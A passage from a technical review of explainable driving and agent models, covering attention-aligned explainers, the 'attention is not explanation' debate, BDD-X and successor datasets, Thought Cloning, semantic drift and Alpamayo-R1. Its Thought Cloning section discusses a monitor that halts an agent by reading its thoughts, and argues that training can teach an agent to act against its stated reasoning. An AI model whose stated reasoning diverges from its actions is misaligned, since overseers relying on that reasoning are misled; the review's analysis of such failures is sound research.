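One published example shows what alignment is meant to achieve. A vehicle ahead is moving slowly, and the controller's map highlights it. The aligned explainers give reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The unaligned explainer's map misses the vehicle, and it gives the reason "because it's turning to the right". Alignment corrected the explanation if the controller did slow down for that vehicle.

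The KL penalty applies only to the map, not to the words, so *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) goes too far in describing it as enforcing that the explanations refer to the features the controller found salient. A region's weight does not determine which object in it the explainer will mention, or which property of that object. For example, the controller's map could be identical for a red light and a green one. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, more cautiously and accurately describes the aligned maps as creating a dependency between the controller and the explanations.

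That dependency may guarantee little. In the earlier example, the policy brakes whenever the car ahead does, while the human reason for braking is a red light. Suppose the controller gives a weight of 0.7 to the car ahead, 0.2 to the light and 0.1 to the kerb, and the explainer's map matches perfectly, so that the KL penalty is 0. A weight of 0.2 still leaves the explainer enough information to recognize the light, and nothing in the loss penalizes it for producing the annotator's "because the light is red", which is false because the policy is responding to the car ahead.

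The controller's output may depend partly on information outside the current image, because it also receives the car's recent motion and its LSTM carries information from earlier frames. A car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing for another moment, so a controller could predict continued braking largely from the speed measurements. The attention map would still highlight some part of the image, because its weights have to add up to 1, and the explainer would present that part as a reason.

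Kim and colleagues describe another difficulty when discussing why strong alignment did worse with the judges. A controller may attend to a place where a stop sign could be, even if there is none, and they suggest that such regions confuse the explainer. A careful driver drives on partly because they have checked such a place and found it empty. An explanation that mentioned this check could be faithful, but annotators mostly write about what is there, apart from general remarks that the road is clear.

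The evaluation could even penalize faithful explanations. The test videos show a human driving, and the reference sentences explain what that person did. If the controller wrongly predicts that the car should accelerate towards a red light because the road ahead is empty, "because the road is clear" might explain its decision accurately. But that explanation would get low automatic scores and the judges would mark it wrong, since the car in the video stops.

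Kim and colleagues call their explanations introspective, but they conclude more modestly that basing them on the controller's state "improves their plausibility from a human perspective". They consider this a good sign, which it would be if the controller usually relied on the same things as people do. The aligned explainers meet the first half of the researchers' definition of introspective because they draw on the controller's internal state. The second half requires a causal relationship between what the explanation mentions and what the controller does, which none of the experiments measured.

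### Whether attention explains a network's output

The explanation would only be as good as the attention map, even if the explainer described the map perfectly. In 2019, researchers studying language-processing networks began to argue about whether attention weights explain an output at all.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention is a faithful explanation, the weights should agree with other measures of which inputs matter, such as how much the output changes when one word is left out, and different weights should lead to a different output. They tested mainly LSTM networks that read text in both directions, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

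Neither property held consistently. For film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and a measure of the output's sensitivity to each word was about 0.37, where 1 would mean complete agreement. The researchers also searched trained networks for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", as a person would expect, but weights that emphasized "was" instead produced effectively the same output.

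Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, whereas a working network produces them with a component trained together with the rest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that showing a rival explanation is possible requires training a whole network that produces the rival weights. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

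The simplest test they proposed was to give every word the same weight and retrain the network. This barely lowered the score for sorting news articles into two topics, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain that network's decisions. For detecting diabetes in hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they fed the learned weights to a much simpler network that processes each word alone. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter. On anaemia records, however, the weights from the network trained to attend differently worked just as well as the originals.

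Neither paper examined driving, and the results may not transfer directly. The correlations were probably weak partly because a two-way LSTM mixes information from the whole text into its summary at each word, so a high weight at "waste" can also reflect other words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that keeps the words separate, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. Kim's controller applies its weights to image regions before its LSTM, and each region's features come mainly from one part of the picture. Its map may therefore be more trustworthy than the ones that did badly in 2019, but this still needs to be tested.

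The objection about alternative attention weights would matter a great deal for the explanations. If two attention maps could produce the same acceleration from the same image, an explainer aligned with one might cite a traffic light, while an explainer aligned with the other might cite a pedestrian. The explanation would then depend on which map training happened to produce, even though the car would drive the same way with either.

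The controller could also easily be tested with equal attention weights. The closest published comparison is between a simpler controller and one with both attention and an LSTM added. With a single video frame as input, the average error in course fell from 12.1 to 10.2 degrees, but the error in acceleration hardly changed, from 6.92 to 6.87 m/s². With several frames and the car's motion as additional inputs, the acceleration error fell much more, from 6.09 to 2.29 m/s². The LSTM's memory of earlier moments could account for much of that drop. Without a run with equal weights, nobody knows how much the attention map contributes to the decisions it is supposed to explain.

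The dispute is unlikely to end soon, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023). *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests avoiding it when the aim is to find out which inputs mattered, by using saliency methods, which exist for that purpose, instead of attention. The Ms. Pac-Man researchers did something similar when they painted over a ghost and recomputed the Q-value. For the car, one could erase the vehicle ahead from the image and see whether the controller still brakes.

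Newer work also intervenes inside driving networks. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, break a driving model's internal activity into concepts people can interpret, then change individual concepts and observe the effect on the planned route. They report that such changes can correct driving errors and improve overall performance. If changing a concept changes the route, that is much stronger evidence of a cause than a bright spot on an attention map.

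Attention maps may also be a poor way to inform passengers, even when they are accurate. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks in which attention weights agreed well with measures of importance, and still concluded from human studies that attention maps were unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. This supports Kim and colleagues' decision to add sentences, which they expected to be more convenient for passengers than replaying a map.

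### What later researchers found in BDD-X

BDD-X has remained in use longer than the controller it was collected for. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a benchmark for explainable driving, and many studies use it to test models that combine vision and language. Some of these models generate explanations directly from video of a human driver. Their scores measure how well they imitate an observer, and an explainer does not score higher for having access to a controller's internal state.

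Zadeh and colleagues analysed 16,392 of the explanations, joining each description to its reason. They average 13.8 words. Language models sorted them into 32 kinds of driving situation and matched the human labels in 91% of the cases where two human experts agreed with each other. A few situations dominate the collection, including following other vehicles, obeying traffic signals and keeping to the speed limit. Others, such as roundabouts and road closures, hardly appear.

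Most of the explanations also follow one of a few grammatical patterns, naming the car, its action and sometimes a cause. Zadeh and colleagues suggest that designers could therefore fill in templates, which would be easier to control and audit than generated free text. The uneven coverage is a problem for an explainer trained on the dataset, because there are thousands of examples of traffic lights and very few of the unusual situations in which a passenger is most likely to want an explanation. A model can raise its average score by learning the common reasons well.

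Researchers from the same university have since asked drivers for their own reasons, which Kim and colleagues considered difficult. In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that observers can only reconstruct plausible reasons from outside. They recruited 37 experienced drivers and driving instructors to drive a set route through Brisbane for about 40 minutes each, and kept the data from 35 of them. Drivers could comment at any time. A researcher in the front seat asked for reasons only after a manoeuvre was complete and it was safe to do so, and an engineer in the back flagged other events for later. After the drive, participants watched clips of the events that still needed an explanation. This procedure is a practical way to collect reasons during a task that cannot stop every few seconds, a problem the Frogger researchers left open.

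The result is 2,050 explained events, fewer than a tenth of the number in BDD-X. About 69% of the explanations given in the car include a prediction of what might happen next. In about 9% of the events, the researchers also recorded why a driver decided not to do something, such as change lanes. An observer who annotates visible actions would easily miss these decisions.

Drivers' own reasons may suit a cloned controller better than observers' reasons, but they can also include information the controller could not have used. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues illustrate their labels with a driver who slows for an amber light because a car close behind might not stop in time. Kim's controller has only a forward-facing camera, so a car behind could not have caused it to slow. An explainer trained on such sentences would learn to cite traffic the controller cannot detect.

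*CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) also tries to make explanations easier to check. According to the paper, BDD-X gives the time and cause of an action but not the cause's location, and a program cannot verify its reasons because they are free text. For the paper's own dataset, experts spent between half an hour and two hours on each 20-second clip. They recorded what every relevant road user did and linked each action to its causes, for example the car's stop to a van's stop, and the van's stop to a stop sign. A program can compare a model's explanation with this record item by item, so it would not treat "red" and "green" as nearly the same answer.

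This would remove most of the trouble with word-matching scores. But the experts who drew the causal links, like the BDD-X annotators, were explaining the scene, so a controller that stops for the wrong reason would still get a perfect score if its explanation mentioned the stop sign. Other researchers focused on the network's structure. In BDD-OIA, a follow-up dataset with fixed categories of reasons, one network can learn to predict the action and the reasons together.

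## Thought Cloning: training one agent to speak and act

Kim and colleagues froze their driving controller before training its explainer, so the sentences could not affect how the car drove. In *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), the agent instead writes a short text called a thought at every step, such as "open red door to explore", and then chooses an action with that thought as part of its input. The thought works more like a plan than a rationale because it describes what the agent is about to do.

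Thought Cloning extends behavioural cloning by training the agent to copy the thought recorded at each step as well as the action.

### Two networks and one loss

The first network, the Thought Generator, receives the mission (the task, stated in words), everything the agent has observed so far, and its earlier thoughts. From these it writes the next thought. The second network, the Action Generator, receives the mission, the observations and the current thought, and picks the action. Training minimizes

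L = Σ [− α log π_u(thₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, th₁…thₜ₋₁) − log π_l(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thₜ)]

where m is the mission, and oₜ, thₜ and aₜ are the observation, thought and action at step t. π_u and π_l are the probabilities that the two networks give to the recorded thought and the recorded action. The number α sets how much the thoughts count, and Hu and Clune set it to 2.

Suppose that at one step the agent gives the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the recorded action a probability of 0.8. The step then contributes

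−2 log 0.5 − log 0.8 = 1.39 + 0.22 = 1.61

The thought accounts for 86% of this loss. Even with α = 1, it would contribute 0.69, three times as much as the action. The probabilities of the words multiply, so a six-word thought has a probability of only about 0.5 even if the network gives every word a probability of 0.89, whereas the action is a single choice among six.

### A solver's plans in place of human thoughts

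No human supplied the thoughts used in the experiments, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Imitating Human Thinking". Hu and Clune used BabyAI, a simulated grid world of nine rooms with doors and coloured balls, keys and boxes. A typical mission is "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors, so it has to search the rooms. A hard mission can take hundreds of steps.

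BabyAI comes with a solver, a program that uses handwritten rules to plan a solution to any mission. Hu and Clune wrote further rules to translate the solver's internal state into words. If the solver is heading for a red door to search the room behind it, the thought is "open red door to explore". They produced 1 million trajectories this way, each containing a thought and an action for every step of one mission. To imitate the noise in real recordings, they gave each step a 1% chance of inserting a random thought accompanied by one to six random actions.

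Apart from the noise, these labels were accurate explanations of the solver's actions. The solver moved towards the red door because its plan contained that door, and the sentence was based on that plan. Nobody can verify the explanations of a Frogger player or a BDD-X annotator in this way, and the reasons they give may be guesses.

This makes BabyAI a favourable case for the method. The thought always carries information about the next action, so an Action Generator that uses it will predict better. Human commentary is less closely tied to what people do, so the gain from it could be smaller. True labels also do not guarantee that the trained agent's thoughts are true, because the agent is a different system from the solver and may reach the same action in another way.

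### How much the thoughts improved the policy

The table gives the share of new missions that each agent completed on BabyAI's hardest level, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning with a network as large as Thought Cloning's | 91.9% |
| The same large network with twice as many recordings | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning's network, trained on actions only | 65.5% |
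| Thought Cloning | 96.2% |

Thought Cloning failed on 3.8% of the missions and behavioural cloning on 8.8%, so adding the thoughts more than halved the failure rate. Thought Cloning also learned faster, and its lead was statistically significant at every stage of training the researchers compared.

The fourth agent is an ablation that keeps both networks but removes the thoughts to copy. Hu and Clune use it to argue that Thought Cloning's success does not come from its larger number of weights. But the ablation did far worse than plain behavioural cloning, and its results varied widely between runs. This suggests that the two-part design is hard to train without labelled thoughts, which makes the ablation a weak control. The large behavioural cloning network is a better one, and Thought Cloning beats it by about four points.

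Some of those four points could have another cause. Hu and Clune used a learning rate (the size of the corrections during training) ten times as high for Thought Cloning as for behavioural cloning, whose settings they kept from earlier BabyAI work. They also did not train an agent on thoughts shuffled between missions, which would have shown whether the content of the thoughts mattered.

### Unfamiliar missions

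Hu and Clune then tested the agents on missions unlike those in training. They measured difficulty by the number of steps in the solver's solution and by the mission's complexity. For complexity, most tasks count as 1, putting one object next to another counts as 2, and each constraint on the order of tasks adds 1. The mission with the key and the blue ball has a complexity of 3. Training missions averaged 84 steps and a complexity of 2.7. The hardest test missions took more than 425 steps or had a complexity of 9, and either kind had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing in training.

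Thought Cloning beat behavioural cloning at every difficulty, and its lead grew as the missions became less familiar. After further training on the unfamiliar missions, it was still ahead, except at complexity 4, where both agents were almost perfect.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's and left the Action Generator unchanged. The agent then completed nearly all missions, even the hardest, so its earlier failures came mostly from poor thoughts rather than poor control. The result is also good evidence that the thoughts affect the actions, since better thoughts could not have helped if the Action Generator had ignored them.

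### Stopping the agent by reading its thoughts

If an agent's thoughts come before its actions, a program can read them and stop the agent before it does something unsafe. Hu and Clune call this Precrime Intervention. They tested it with three behaviours, defining one at a time as unsafe: touching any red item, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission required. A monitor halted the agent whenever it generated a thought about carrying out the unsafe behaviour. This almost eliminated unsafe behaviour in all three tests, and the agent did not need retraining when the definition of "unsafe" changed.

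The monitor works because the agent reliably states what it will do. Hu and Clune measured how often the agent named an action in its thoughts before taking it, excluding movement, and found near-perfect scores even on unfamiliar missions. But the agent had learned from a solver whose thoughts name the action and object in a few fixed words, and it had no incentive to conceal anything. A person who talks while playing may be less specific, saying "let's grab that", or may say nothing. Hu and Clune measured how often unsafe behaviour still occurred, but not how often the monitor halted an agent that would have behaved safely.

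Stating an action also doesn't fully explain it. When the agent writes "open red door to explore" and opens the red door, it has correctly stated what it would do. The tests did not measure whether it opened the door in order to explore, or whether it would have opened the door without that thought.

### Recordings of people thinking aloud are scarce

Hu and Clune expect the method to work best with large collections of people talking while they act, such as videos of computer games. These videos contain a lot of irrelevant talk ("please subscribe to my channel"), which they propose to filter out with language models. The videos also lack a record of the actions, so another program has to infer them from the images.

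Researchers have since recorded words and actions together. For *Game-TARS* (2025), players spoke their thoughts while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. Players were told to voice their thoughts at three or more key moments per minute, so most actions have no thought of their own. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), 64 people thought aloud while working out the rules of unfamiliar games. The collection contains 144 successful trajectories with 136,876 actions. Thought Cloning had roughly 85 million recorded steps, more than 600 times as many.

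The usual workaround is to have a language model write the thoughts afterwards. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a person's recorded mouse and keyboard actions with screenshots, and reconstructs the thought behind each action. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a similar procedure for screen recordings, in which the model also receives an image from after the action and what the speaker said up to a minute later. The resulting thoughts can include hindsight, as the 2018 Frogger sentences could. An agent trained on them also learns from a model's guesses about a person's reasons instead of the person's own account.

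### Choosing a word blocks the training signal

Training adjusts each weight using the slope of the loss, which shows whether a slightly larger or smaller weight would lower the loss. For training to improve the thoughts using the Action Generator's mistakes, this signal would have to pass back through the words.

The action loss can't train the Thought Generator through the words it outputs, because choosing a word is a discrete step. Suppose the Thought Generator gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and "blue" 0.40, and outputs "red". If a small change in a weight raises "red" to 0.61, the word stays the same, so the Action Generator receives the same input and the action loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero and provides no information about whether "blue" would have led to a better action.

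Hu and Clune got around this in the ablation by passing on the Thought Generator's raw scores for the words instead of the words. The training signal can flow back through the scores, but nothing keeps them close to English, so people can no longer read them as thoughts. In Thought Cloning itself, the Thought Generator learns only from the recorded thoughts. This keeps the thoughts in readable English, but the agent cannot learn that a different thought would have worked better.

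### The two losses can compete

In a network with shared layers, a weight that improves the sentences may make the actions worse. Thought Cloning largely avoids this because Hu and Clune's formula gives each network its own weights. No signal passes back through the words, so the thought term trains one network and the action term trains the other. The 86% share in the worked example therefore matters much less than it would if both terms trained the same weights.

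In some agents, a single language model writes the reasoning and chooses the action. *Dyna-Think* (2025) reports that training such an agent on long reasoning texts made it perform worse when the texts included simulations or knowledge unrelated to the final action. To address this, *Dyna-Think* cut the reasoning down to the parts relevant to the action before training.

Language can also fail to help in BabyAI. Hu and Clune compare their agent with Think Before You Act, an earlier method in which one network alternates between producing reasoning and actions. That method completed 85.2% of the missions, fewer than behavioural cloning without any language. The networks differ in other ways, so sharing weights between reasoning and acting may not explain the lower score.

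### The agent trains on correct thoughts but acts on its own

Early in training, the Thought Generator writes gibberish, and an Action Generator that received it would learn to ignore thoughts altogether. Hu and Clune therefore used teacher forcing, which gives the Action Generator the recorded thought instead of the generated one. But recorded thoughts are not available when the agent acts alone.

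At first, the researchers kept teacher forcing at 100% throughout training. The agent did well in training but often failed in tests. In one run, it wrote the wrong thought "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and kept to it until the time limit at step 2,880. It had never received a wrong thought in training, so it had no practice in abandoning one. The researchers then tried switching teacher forcing abruptly from 100% to 0%, and the agent began to produce thoughts such as "open blue" and "pickup door door".

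The schedule that worked steadily lowers the share of recorded thoughts given to the Action Generator from 100% to 0%, replacing them with the agent's own. The finished agent still had wrong thoughts, but it could drop them and try another door. Hu and Clune found the fault by reading the agent's thoughts, which can be useful for finding faults even if they are not complete explanations.

The schedule probably makes the agent's thoughts less faithful to its actions. When the Action Generator receives the agent's own thought, it is still trained to reproduce the solver's recorded action. Suppose the agent writes "pickup blue box" where the solver turned towards a grey door. The loss is lower if the Action Generator turns towards the door despite the thought. This helps the agent complete missions, but it also trains the agent to act against its words when they are wrong, which would mislead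 an observer who relied on them.

### The action network can ignore the thought

Even without that pressure, the Action Generator does not need the thought, because it also receives the mission and all the observations, and behavioural cloning completes 91.2% of the missions from those inputs alone. The loss measures whether the thought and the action were each right, but not whether the thought led to the action.

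Removing the observations from the Action Generator's input would force it to rely on the thought, but a thought like "open red door to explore" is not enough to choose an action, because it doesn't specify whether the door is to the left or the right. In BabyAI, the test with the solver's thoughts makes it unlikely that the agent generally ignores its thoughts. The risk of this is greater with human commentary, because remarks with little information about the next action are less useful for predicting it.

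### Rewards for acting do not keep the words true

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) uses a small game to analyse a further problem for agents that learn from reward. One program, the instructor, sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". A second program, the executor, sees only the message and presses a button. Both receive a reward if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square, regardless of which message was sent.

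Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape, and θ_E the probability that the executor presses the button named in the message. They succeed if both follow the usual meaning or both reverse it, so the chance of a reward is

θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

Suppose the executor starts with a fair grasp of English (θ_E = 0.6) and the instructor with a poor one (θ_I = 0.3). The chance of a reward is 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46. Since the instructor usually names the wrong button, the executor can do better by pressing the other one, and training lowers θ_E. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever θ_E + θ_I starts below 1, the executor ends at θ_E = 0, where it presses blue every time it receives "push red". Once the instructor has adapted as well, the pair wins every round using "push red" to mean "push blue" and vice versa.

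Jacob and colleagues call this semantic drift. To prevent it, they have several instructors with different tasks share one executor, so that a private code that suits one instructor fails with another. They prove that this prevents drift in the small game if the executor starts above one half and the instructors start alike, and they report less drift in a complex strategy game. Thought Cloning avoids this drift because it never trains on reward. Later developers, however, have used reward to train driving models that write out their reasoning, and some added a separate reward for agreement between words and actions. Sharing an executor only stabilizes the meaning of commands. An executor that presses red when told "push red" is following the command, but the command doesn't explain why it should press red.

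### Three other joint models

Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) introduced the same strategy game in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* and trained a pair of networks on orders that people gave each other (this Hu is not the co-author of *Thought Cloning*). Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained one network to predict both driving actions and the reasons for them. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to predict explanations in addition to learning from reward. The table shows how well each model acted with and without language.

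| Model | Measure | Without language | With language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Games won against an agent without language | 41.2% | 57.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | F1 score for actions | 0.675 | 0.734 |
| Lampinen and colleagues, flat room | Correct object chosen | 61.9% | 91.3% |
| Lampinen and colleagues, 3D room | Correct object chosen | 29.5% | 92.7% |

Language helped the policy in all three, but they differ in what the language described and in whether anyone compared it with the policy.

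### Orders in a strategy game

In Hu and colleagues' game, players gather resources, build an army and destroy the enemy's base. In each recorded game, two people played as one side against a program. One, the instructor, wrote orders but could not use the controls. The other, the executor, used the controls and had to carry out the orders rather than try to win. The researchers collected 76,045 instructions, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine", from 5,392 games.

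In these recordings the words influenced the actions, because one person read them before acting. This connects words to actions more strongly than an annotator's comment on a finished move does. But orders seldom include reasons, so an observer can learn from the agent's language what it is trying to do, though usually not why.

One network learned to choose the instruction a person would have given from the 500 most frequent instructions. The other learned to copy the human executor's actions, given the last five instructions. Each network had its own loss, so learning to choose instructions did not interfere with learning to act, and the two were used together only during play.

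The agent without language won 41.2% of its games against a copy of itself. With language, the agent won 57.9% and lost 30.5%. When the executor received each instruction as a single code instead of a string of words, the agent won 49.6%. About half of the gain therefore came from having instructions, and the other half from the words in them, which let the network apply what it had learned from "build 3 dragons" to similar orders.

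Hu and colleagues compared the generated instructions with human ones and watched games, but they did not measure how often the actions followed the instructions. In the games they watched, most instructions were sensible and the executor carried them out. But the executor also acted without instructions, partly because some people had done so, and the instructor ordered attacks with units it did not have. At those times, anyone reading the instructions would have misunderstood what the agent was doing.

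### Driving actions with fixed reasons

Xu and colleagues built BDD-OIA from 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. Each clip shows at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Mechanical Turk workers marked which of four actions were possible (going forward, stopping or slowing down, and moving left or right) and which of 21 fixed reasons applied, for example "traffic light is green". Unlike BDD-X, the dataset has no free text, so the explainer selects reasons from the fixed list.

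One network analyses the image and predicts both the actions and the reasons from the same features. Its loss is

L = L_A + λ L_E

where L_A measures the errors in the actions and L_E the errors in the reasons. This is the case in which the two losses could compete, and Xu and colleagues varied λ to find out.

| Weight of the reasons (λ) | F1 for actions | F1 for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions only) | 0.675 | – |
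| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| Reasons only | – | 0.418 |

Each increase in the weight on reasons improved the predicted actions, and training on actions did not make the reasons worse. The largest gain, from 0.419 to 0.630, was for moving left, an action with relatively few examples. Xu and colleagues explain that a network trained only on the action "slow down" has to learn that the red light is the cause, while the reason label identifies the light. They did not test a λ between 1 and "reasons only", where the two tasks might have competed.

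They describe this as teaching the network about causes. A simpler explanation is that the 21 extra labels help it recognize lights, lanes and riders, which is useful for choosing an action whether or not the network learns what causes what. Training with labels for objects irrelevant to driving would have distinguished between the two explanations. "Policy" here means a judgement about which actions are possible, which the network makes from the last frame of each clip without driving the car.

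Xu and colleagues scored the reasons only against the workers' labels. The F1 score of 0.422 is low, and the average falls to 0.208 when each of the 21 reasons counts equally, however rare. The network is therefore considerably better at choosing actions than at giving the same reasons as the workers. It might choose an action for the right reason but report the wrong one, or choose it for the wrong reason but report the right one, and these scores would not detect either mismatch.

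The labels also have faults. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. The worker may have seen one earlier in the clip, but a network that receives only the last frame would learn to mention a light that is absent from its input. After removing duplicates and images with missing labels, *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) kept 7,946 images for training, about half of the 16,082 that Xu and colleagues had used.

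### Explanations that changed what the agent relied on

Lampinen and colleagues placed an agent in a room with four objects, one of which was unique in a single respect, such as colour or texture. The agent received a reward for choosing that object. During training, a program supplied sentences that described the object next to the agent or, after a choice, explained why it was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent learned to predict these sentences from the same internal memory it used to choose actions.

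In this design, unlike in Thought Cloning, the policy never receives the sentence, so predicting it can influence actions only by changing the shared layers during training. Lampinen and colleagues multiplied the explanation loss by about 0.03 in the main tests so that it roughly matched the reinforcement learning losses early on. Giving the agent the explanations as input, instead of training it to predict them, did not improve performance. Doing both was worse than prediction alone, presumably because the agent could copy the sentence without learning what it meant.

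In the 3D room, the agent without explanations scored 29.5%, little better than the 25% it would get by guessing. In the flat room, it learned to use position and partly colour, but never shape or texture. Predicting explanations helped the agent learn to use features beyond these easy ones, but gave no advantage when only position and colour mattered.

The effect was even larger in a task that required the agent to experiment. The agent had three trials in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which feature earned the reward, then a fourth trial worth ten times as much. On the hard version, it succeeded 90.5% of the time with explanations and 24.6% without.

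Lampinen and colleagues also ran a control missing from the other studies, in which they trained agents on explanations drawn at random from all possible ones. These brought no benefit. Explanations that fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour helped somewhat in the flat room but did not help with the experiments. The gain therefore came from the content of the explanations, not merely from the extra task of predicting language.

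Just as the BabyAI thoughts accurately described the solver, the program's sentences accurately described the task. But they explained why a choice earned a reward, not why the agent made it. An agent that picks the striped object by luck still learns to produce "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped".

One of their experiments comes close to testing whether an agent's words match its policy. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could rely on any of the three. Each agent learned explanations that mentioned only one of these features, and the feature differed between agents. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it relied on.

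| Explanations mentioned | Chose by that feature | Chose by it with no explanations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95.5% | 55.4% |
| Shape | 87.5% | 24.2% |
| Texture | 86.2% | 15.4% |

All these agents received the same reward, so the explanations changed what they relied on. Training on human sentences could likewise make an agent act for reasons more like the ones people give, rather than only teaching it to state those reasons while its policy stays the same. The explanations match the agents' choices only on average, so any single explanation could be wrong. The agent trained on shape explanations chose by something else in about one test in eight, even though shape was the only reason it had learned to give.

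## Driving models trained on annotated reasoning and then by reinforcement learning

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a self-driving model of the same name that, unlike the joint models above, received a reward for making its words match its actions. The model first learned to copy annotated reasons and recorded driving. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving reasons close to the annotated ones, choosing paths that agreed with its reasons, and driving safely.

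Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text and movements. It receives two seconds of video from two front cameras, along with the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason, such as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". It then predicts the car's path for about the next six seconds. The part that predicts the path receives the images and the motion as well as the reason, so it could predict the path without using the reason, much as Thought Cloning's Action Generator could choose actions without using the thought.

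NVIDIA's page for the paper is titled *Alpamayo 1*, a newer name for the model. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the family also included Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super by August 2026.

### Reasons limited to two seconds of video

The researchers built Chain of Causation, a dataset of 700,000 video segments labeled with reasons for a human driver's actions. People wrote or verified only about a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. The researchers planned to add more training on the human labels later.

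To prevent the hindsight that was possible in BDD-X and other earlier datasets, the NVIDIA researchers divide each eight-second sample at a keyframe, usually half a second before the car begins to react. Human annotators then work in this order:

1. They watch the two seconds before the keyframe and list everything that might influence the driver, such as a traffic light or a cyclist.
2. They watch all eight seconds, discard clips with illegal or unsafe driving, and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list. They can choose one decision about speed and one about steering.
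3. They write a reason for the decision, using only items from the first list, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant.

The labelling tool keeps the two parts of the video separate. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20% of them. One labelling rule is to prefer the immediate cause. For example, if the car is third in the queue at a red light, the reason for stopping is the stopped car ahead, not the light.

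This procedure stops annotators from citing things the driver could not have seen, but they still choose among the visible causes with hindsight. Suppose an annotator has listed a cyclist on the right and a parked van further ahead. Once the video shows the car moving left early, the cyclist seems the obvious reason, even if the driver was thinking about the van. The reasons are more constrained than those in BDD-X, but they are still an observer's reconstruction. For the automatic labels, the separation depends on prompting the language model to look for causes in the first two seconds.

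GPT-5 also graded 2,000 of the labels by answering true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers matched human answers 92% of the time. The human answers provide an independent check, since GPT-5 may have written the labels it graded.

### What copying the reasons added to driving

The model first learns to predict paths without reasons. It represents a path as 64 pairs of numbers, each giving an acceleration and a curvature, and treats each number like a word. It then learns to copy both the reason and the path from the Chain of Causation data. The loss has the same form as Thought Cloning's, except that one network learns both parts. When the car drives, a second network, the action expert, uses the first network's internal activity to produce a smooth path.

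The researchers compared three versions of a small model with half a billion weights. Each version received the planned route and proposed six paths per scene. The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

| Trained to produce | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Basic moves and path | 0.821 | 0.928 |
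| Reason and path | 0.794 | 0.868 |

In challenging scenes, training on reasons reduced the error by 0.126 m, or about 13%. Training on basic moves such as "gentle decelerate", which state no cause, reduced it by 0.066 m. About half of the benefit may therefore come from describing the manoeuvre, and the other half from the rest of the reason.

The researchers also had the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The version that writes reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the path-only version. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. This drop, which the paper presents as a 25% reduction, amounts to less than one scenario, and the reported uncertainty is two to three percentage points on each figure. In a test of computing speed, writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each decision.

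After this stage, the model's written reasoning could still contradict its path. At one stop sign, it correctly wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. As in Thought Cloning, the supervised loss does not reward agreement between the reasoning and the path.

### Three rewards, none of them computed by people

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produces several reason-and-path pairs for the same scene, and each pair receives a reward. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the rewards within the group. In the version the paper gives, pair i has the weight

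wᵢ = exp(β(rᵢ − r̄)) / Σⱼ exp(β(rⱼ − r̄))

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average, and β sets how strongly differences count. Training makes pairs with high weights more probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version.

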